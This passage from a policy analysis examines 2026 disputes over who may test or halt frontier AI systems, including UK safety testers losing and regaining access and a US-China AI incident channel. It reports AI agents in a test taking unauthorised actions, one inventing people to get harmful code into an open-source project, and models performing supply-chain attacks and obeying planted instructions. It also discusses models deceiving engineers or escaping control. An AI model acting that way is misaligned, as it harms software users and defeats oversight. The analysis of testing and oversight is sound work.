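Kratsios had said much the same to the Council a year earlier. American models had since entered the computers of other companies and of an allied government, and the heads of two leading American developers had just told the Council that AI could endanger humanity or escape its control. The administration still did not change its public position. The 2026 refusal is therefore better evidence of shielding than the 2025 refusal, although it again reached only the third step and concerned no named system.

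Barrot told the Council that countries must regulate AI as they once had to regulate the atom. In 1946, however, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control on terms that protected its lead, and the Soviet Union refused. This time the United States refused outright, even though its own companies were asking for controls. The companies' support makes shielding a system harder in one respect, because keeping it running when the engineers who maintain it want to stop is much harder than keeping foreign inspectors out.

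The United States could also have vetoed any binding resolution. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not "in the driver's seat" on AI but that nobody had yet shut it out. Kratsios had objected only to new global structures, which did not rule out testing arrangements between friendly governments. The next day, Politico reported that the White House had interrupted the most important of these arrangements.

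### British testers lose access and regain it

Since 2023 leading developers had voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release. This was about as close as any government had come to inspecting another country's frontier AI. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, configurations the public never saw, and internal security information. Anthropic also said it had changed its safeguards because of what they found.

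Early in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting the institute test it first, which initially seemed to be the company's own choice. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic appeared to have complied. OpenAI declined to comment.

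The date of the White House's request is unclear. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) places the decision at the end of September, but Anthropic was already withholding the model by the 9th. Either the request came before the end of the month, or Anthropic first withheld the model for another reason.

A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The explanation makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and Trump's June executive order had already provided for the American government to see such models before other trusted partners.

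But giving a model to a few government testers is different from releasing it, and Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. The institute had also tested Mythos 5, which likewise went only to selected American organisations. The administration did not explain why a policy said to cover every model let Britain examine Mythos 5 but not its successor.

Officials had a stronger argument that they did not use publicly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, on 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. The testers had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the agents could do. According to Ticong, in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. To get harmful code into a genuine open-source project, one agent invented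 people who would persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected it, and investigators found no real harm.

Testing an AI system requires running it, which may let it do damage, whereas an inspector at Dimona could not have set off a bomb by examining the reactor. A host state could therefore reasonably ask foreign inspectors to show that they can contain the system, or insist that they test it on the host's premises. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests after the incident and tightened its own containment. The institute published an account of its security changes on 1 October, shortly before the reported reversal, but nobody has said that this influenced the White House.

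The incident was also a good reason to let the institute see the next model. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. A foreign government could fairly want its own experts to check the model, even though neither figure shows that it was dangerously misaligned. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that, as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access if they are to help developers find weaknesses such as jailbreaks.

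The White House's request amounts to a mild form of the second step of shielding, refusing inspection. It was not an order, it covered new models, and it was meant to last only until American tests were finished. Still, it interrupted the sharing, even though the government had no clear legal power to stop it. AISI nonetheless published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. It reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

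In June Britain had asked for something larger, an exemption from the export controls on Anthropic, and failed to get it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the controls had shut out even security specialists in partner countries. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent a weekend seeking the exemption, and that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. In July Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the White House now valued allies for how they could help the United States win the AI race.

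On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its September decision and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The newspaper credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher, Kommersant and Reuters repeated The Telegraph's account, so their reports do not independently confirm it. The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

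Lobbying by a British minister is a plausible cause, though it is also the explanation British officials would most like to give. The September request was supposed to end once the Americans had tested the models, and they may have finished. The incident-reporting rule of 9 October suggests the administration was becoming more willing to regulate AI anyway. These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence does not show which mattered most.

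Whatever the cause, the United States gave way to Britain, which it had not done in June. Narayan's request was easier to grant. Starmer wanted Britain to use two restricted models, while Narayan wanted a small team of specialists to examine models and report faults that American companies could then fix. Britain also had its institute to offer, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government AI body in the world. The decision still lay with Washington and the developers. Britain gained no right to test a model, let alone to have one withdrawn, and the White House could make the same request again.

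Washington would probably have answered a rival differently. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. American officials could hardly invite Chinese experts to examine a model they feared China would steal. But China, unlike Britain, could offer to suspend or open up a comparable system of its own.

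The two allies then turned to rules they could make themselves. On 12 October Narayan was due to announce that operators of critical infrastructure in Britain would face tighter duties to report AI-related security breaches, and to argue that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review after the Medicare breach, and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Such laws can require a company to answer to the British or Australian government for what its models do in that country, but they don't allow either government to enter a data centre in the United States or switch off its computers.

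## China's position and the talks between the two powers, 2026

At the United Nations in September 2026, China asked for much of what the United States refused, but it did not offer its own systems for inspection. China's leaders decide such matters in private, so outsiders must judge their position from their public statements, their treatment of Chinese developers, and what they have agreed with Washington.

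### What China asked for

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke at the Security Council session where Kratsios rejected new global structures. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), Fu warned major powers against using a lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". China also asked for more cooperation on open-source AI and public oversight of technology companies.

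China did not support the mostly European call for binding rules that month, for reasons that are unclear. It may not want binding limits on its companies, or it may prefer to write the rules in the UN or in the world AI organisation it proposed in 2025. In 2023 it had also asked for decisions by consensus, which would let it block a rule it disliked.

Xi's position is that AI must always remain under human control. In September he told Trump at the White House that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep it there, as Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported. He repeated the phrase when the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese-language account from Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's *anquan* risks. *Anquan* can mean either safety or security.

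A foreign government that wanted a Chinese model stopped could quote Xi's statement on human control to Beijing. But Xi did not say which humans should have control, and Chinese officials could reply that a model is under human control as long as the Chinese state can direct it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, describes a similar official phrase for military AI, "safe, reliable, controllable", as placing final authority with the state.

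### Beijing's hold on its developers

The essay calls the Chinese system "state steering". The government makes companies file their models, and it can also review their security, allocate computing power, choose whose products to buy and give informal instructions. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, adds model evaluation and AI risk management throughout a system's life. So Beijing could probably halt a domestic model without the legal improvisation that Washington needed in June.

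The Chinese government could also stop a company from cooperating with foreigners. China has required licences to export some algorithms since 2020. In January 2026 its commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with export rules, even though Manus had already moved to Singapore. A Chinese developer that wanted foreign experts to study a suspect model might need government permission to send them the files.

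China is also trying to rely less on foreign chips, which would weaken one means of pressuring it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it wanted to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, threatening to cut off chips will still put some pressure on China for a while.

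The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has good reasons not to seize its AI companies, because a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. It says this might change after events such as a serious accident, a crisis over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough that left China dependent on private firms whose priorities differed from the state's. Even then, the essay predicts that Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and limits on foreigners' use of Chinese models.

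An accident at home would give Beijing a reason to stop a suspect model, whereas an American breakthrough would give it a reason to keep the model running and deny foreigners access. If both happened together, nobody outside the leadership could say which would matter more.

According to the same essay, there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the armed forces. That would make a Chinese model less disruptive to suspend than Claude, which American agencies already use. But in June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

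### Models that nobody can recall

Foreigners can already test many Chinese models without the Chinese government's permission. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own computers. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Moonshot and the Chinese government could not have kept Kimi K3 from American and British testers for long either, because its release was imminent.

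Publishing a model's weights lets experts study it much more closely than most inspectors could hope to. They can question it millions of times, retrain it and examine its internal activity, but they still cannot see the training data, the company's incident records or any stronger version that the company keeps for itself. Some Chinese models have unpublished weights, including Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model of 2025. If the armed forces adapted a published model, tests of the public version might miss their changes.

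Publication also makes a shutdown impossible. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, people in 80 countries download it, and researchers then find that it deceives its users. Beijing could close the company's own service and order it to remove the files, but the downloaded copies would keep running. Each of the 80 countries would then be a host state and would have to find and stop the copies on its own territory.

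Foreign governments could still ask China for the training records, a repaired version, or a promise not to publish the next model until others had tested it. If China refused, it would be protecting the developer's knowledge and future products, since it could no longer protect the published model. It would also have less reason to treat that model as a strategic asset, because its rivals would also have the files.

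China gains influence when other countries build on its models. The Cairo Review essay argues that the American restrictions in June made Chinese models more attractive, since Washington cannot take them away from users. No one else can either, so a request to delay a dangerous model has to come before its release. Foreign testers would then need access to unreleased Chinese models, like the access to American models that British testers have had.

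### What the two governments agreed

Chinese and American officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, says Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when Trump visited China in May 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

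Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had beforehand announced plans for an incident line. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. China published its own statement the next day.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by or in November. They differ most clearly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout the passage on the dialogue. The disagreement is harmless,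 but it shows that the two governments can describe even a simple agreement differently.

Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. Wu also reported a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

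It is also unclear whether the channel is running yet. In early October, Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, an American institute, told Chinese state television that he understood it already was. On 10 November, Bessent still described it only as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods would be much less sensitive than sharing models, but it could still help, because a government is more likely to believe a rival's test results if it knows how the rival tests.

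The Shenzhen meeting produced less written agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on some basic safeguards, but Trump did not explain what they meant by superintelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The two positions are compatible if Trump meant a few understandings with China and no rules for American companies.

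Bessent then announced an agreement on military AI, but described it in three different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. If a general launched an attack and drones then chose their own targets, that would break the first version but arguably not the last.

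The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Voice of America, the American government's broadcaster, reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi was narrower, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

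| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | In the September fact sheet | In the September statement |
| Incident channel | In the September fact sheet | In the September statement |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it before Shenzhen | Absent from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Human control | Bessent described an agreement on military decisions | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

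Other American decisions that week worked against trust. On the Monday before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. After the meeting, Bessent said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

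### Would China stop if the United States did?

Xi's statements and China's support for an international body make it more plausible that China would accept restraint if the United States did. But in Shenzhen Xi called for communication and coordination, which is much less than offering to suspend a model. Trump has publicly rejected restraint, so Beijing has not had to answer a serious American proposal.

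Nuclear history offers evidence for both sides. China and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the same day in September 1996, although China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. The ban was therefore a sacrifice for China, which had more left to learn from testing. But China signed only after finishing its last series of tests that July, and neither country has ratified the treaty. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied.

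In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear weapons. China refused because its arsenal was much smaller. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would happily take part the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

China's two nuclear decisions may help predict its response to limits on AI. The test ban put the same prohibition on both countries, while a limit on existing arsenals could have fixed China in an inferior position. A long pause in AI development could do the same. If each country suspended one comparable model for three months, neither would gain much on the other, so Beijing should find that easier to accept than a long pause. This is an inference from two decisions made under different leaders, and there is no public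 record of how the present leadership would weigh such an offer.

### Is China's support for global rules free?

The record partly supports the sceptical view that China backs global rules because it is behind and has nothing to lose. As long as the United States rejects international control, China can ask for it without opening its laboratories to inspection. China would also have to change little to meet Fu's specific requests, since its companies already answer to regulators at home and publish many of their models. When European leaders asked for binding measures, China did not support them.

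But rules can also disadvantage the country that is behind. A cap on training could prevent China from catching up, an objection it made to nuclear limits in 2020. Inspectors could also find out how many advanced chips China has and how it obtained them. By Abiri's figures, the gap had shrunk sharply by early 2025, yet Xi was still calling for human control and cooperation in November 2026. If Beijing had supported global rules only because it was behind, its support should have weakened as the gap narrowed.

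That consistency is only weak evidence of sincerity, because Beijing can repeat a position without giving anything up. Beijing could provide better evidence by letting foreign testers examine an unreleased Chinese model or by accepting a written duty to report accidents. If the United States refused to do the same, China would have a fair reason to hold back, but outsiders would then be unable to tell whether its offer was sincere or just convenient.

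### Would either side report a suspect system?

American officials and commentators have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets leaders exchange messages quickly, but does not oblige them to send any. China has sometimes chosen not to talk, as on 4 February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

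In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The United States and China could write a similar rule for AI systems that escape their operators, making the country that hosts the system responsible for stopping it.

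Governments are most likely to use such a channel when staying silent would be more dangerous than admitting an embarrassing failure. In October 1986 an explosion crippled a Soviet nuclear-missile submarine in the Atlantic, and Gorbachev informed Reagan the next day. American forces would have noticed the submarine anyway and might have misread the situation. Similarly, if a Chinese AI agent got into an American power company's network, Beijing would have a strong reason to tell Washington that nobody had ordered an attack.

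Washington might not believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. To convince Washington, Beijing might have to hand over the agent's records or help shut it down. That would reveal its methods to a rival, but refusing could lead to retaliation.

A suspect system that had harmed nobody abroad would be much less likely to come up in the talks. Suppose an American company found signs that its best model, still inside the data centre, was deceiving its engineers. Telling Beijing would reveal a weakness in a system that American agencies might be using, and Beijing might speed up its own work or publicise the fault. The October programme on Chinese state television already devoted a long passage to OpenAI's accidents and to the American chatbot that invented a nuclear cargo. The White House would have no obvious reason to supply more material,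 and Beijing would fear the same treatment from American media if it disclosed a fault in a Chinese system.

The governments must also know about an incident before they can report it, and OpenAI was slow to find even the Medicare intrusion. Developers have had to report security incidents to the American government since October, and since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules could give both governments information to share. However, a company might not count signs of deception seen in a laboratory as an incident, so a shared definition would have to include them explicitly for the channel to give warning before a system escaped.
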